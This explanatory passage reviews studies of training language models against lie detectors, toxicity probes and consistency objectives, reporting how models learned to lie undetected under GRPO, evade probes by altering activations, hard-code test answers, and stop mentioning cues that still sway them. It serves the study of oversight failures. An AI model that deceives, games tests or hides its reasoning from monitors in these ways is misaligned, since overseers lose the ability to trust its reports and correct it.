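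| Method | Lies the detector caught when labelling | Answers that were lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Three conditions decided whether training produced honesty or evasion:

- **Detector accuracy.** With GRPO, the share of lies jumped to over 85% once the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of them.
- **Exploration.** With DPO, the share stayed below 25% at realistic detector accuracies and rose only gradually as the detector got worse.
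- **Closeness to an honest model.** GRPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to about 90% undetected lies, and a strong one brought lying close to zero. With a detector that caught about 90%, the penalty mattered much less.

Exploration is dangerous because it can teach a model which lies the detector misses. If the detector catches a share r of lies, a lie picked at random earns an average reward of 2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r. A truthful answer earns 1, which is more whenever r is above one third. At the 57% detection rate, random lying would therefore have earned less than honesty, yet the GRPO model lied almost all the time. It had evidently learned which lies would go undetected, whereas DPO gave its model little chance to do so.

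Setting a lie detector to raise fewer false alarms makes evasion more likely. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to flag 0.1% of truthful answers, it caught about 68% of lies, and when they allowed 1%, it caught about 91%. The 0.1% setting looks more convenient for labellers, but it falls in the range where the model learned to lie under GRPO. These results come from one dataset and models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the thresholds may differ elsewhere.

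Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested both a direct probe penalty and probe-based labels on Gemma 3 1B, before any alignment training. The direct method fine-tuned the model on toxic comments with the loss

L = L_output + λ · p(h)

where p(h) is a fixed probe's estimate that the text is toxic. The other method used DPO and let either a probe or an ordinary text classifier choose the preferred answer. Afterwards, Wehner and Fritz measured how well three kinds of probe could still recognize toxicity: those used in training, others kept out of it, and new ones trained on the finished model. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

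| Training | Toxic answers | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, probe penalty | 35% | 0.942–0.958 | 0.943–0.947 | 0.957–0.973 |
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With the direct penalty, the training probes became slightly worse, while new probes worked as well as before. Partial evasion would produce this pattern, since the information is still present but the old probes detect it less well. The penalty also hardly reduced toxicity. Under DPO, probe-based labels preserved detection better than labels from the text classifier. However, the experiment used one random seed and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three answers.

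Toxicity is easy to see in the text, so a model gains little by hiding it from a probe. *The Obfuscation Atlas* examines a programming task with a stronger incentive to hide, in which models learn to cheat by hard-coding the answers to tests. This cheating arose naturally, whereas earlier studies had rewarded harmful output directly. Training against a deception probe left some models honest, but others became deceptive and evaded the probe, in one case by changing their activations.

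### Cues that a model follows but no longer mentions

Consistency training uses no probe, but it can also hide a fault. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* defines obfuscation as a model learning not to mention a cue that still influences it. BCT's target answer comes from a prompt without the cue, so it never mentions the cue. When a model writes "the argument I was shown supports B", BCT penalizes that sentence as well as the wrong answer. If the model drops only the sentence, it still gives the wrong answer, and someone reading its reasoning loses a useful warning.

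The paper measured this as the share of responses that mentioned the cue, among questions where the cue had switched the model to the suggested answer. BCT lowered this rate substantially in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT OSS 20B, both for the cue used in training and, on average, for five new cues. Training on prompts without cues, as a control, left the rate near its original level, so fine-tuning in general wasn't the cause.

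Chance could explain some of the drop. The test questions are very hard, and a model that switches answers by chance has no influence to report. If BCT removes many of the switches caused by the cues, chance switches make up a larger share of those that remain. But the paper's own method, RMCT, reduced switching on Llama's new cues about as much as BCT did, without a significant drop in mentions, so chance switches probably don't explain the whole effect.

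RMCT avoids direct pressure on the wording because its reward depends only on the chosen answer:

r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

If 40% of responses follow the cue and 5% give the same answer when the cue is absent, RMCT gives a reward of −0.21 to each response that follows the cue and +0.14 to any other, whatever the reasoning says. RMCT didn't entirely prevent obfuscation, since GPT OSS mentioned the training cue less often after RMCT too. It also takes far more computation, with 128 responses for each version of every question.

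The paper argues that ACT has the same problem, because matching activations to those from a cue-free prompt also constrains whether the model mentions the cue. However, the paper tests only BCT and RMCT. The risk with ACT is harder to predict because ACT doesn't train on the response or on the cue's own tokens, so a model may still be influenced by the cue and still be able to mention it.

### Output losses, unused probes and adaptive tests

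Adding an output loss closes part of the gap, because it reaches the later layers and the answer tokens that a hidden-state loss may miss. *Features as Rewards* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning against hallucinations. Its reward multiplies a probe's score by scores for whether the text is legible and whether the answer is on topic. An answer with a probe score of 0.9 but an on-topic score of 0.1 gets a reward of at most 0.09. The method reduced hallucinations by 58%, although this figure includes the effect of picking the best of 32 samples. However, an output loss covers only the training prompts, and in BCT the output loss discouraged models from mentioning cues.

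A trainer can check for evasion with probes held out of training, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. Wehner and Fritz found that new probes trained afterwards usually work just as well, so holding out many probes may be unnecessary. However, new probes need labelled examples from the finished model. A text classifier can easily label toxicity, but labelling a lie requires knowing the truth. The trainer must also not choose between models by their scores on a held-out probe, because this would favour models that happen to evade it.

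Neither check replaces testing the behaviour itself, and each fault needs its own test. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, one model had emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour learned from narrow training, and ACT and BCT each reduced this fault by about 17%. In another model, which relied on a spurious correlation, the fault grew by 9.5% under ACT and shrank by 13.2% under BCT. With 20 measurements each, both of these changes could be due to chance.

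If the fault is weakness to attacks, the tests should be adaptive, with an attacker who knows the defence and adjusts to it. Mustafa and colleagues ran such a test, and accuracy on attacked images fell only from 46.7% to 44.75%. But a later test on a version of their network found accuracy of 0.28%. A defender's own test can guarantee little, because a failed attack gives only an upper limit on robustness, which a better attack may lower.
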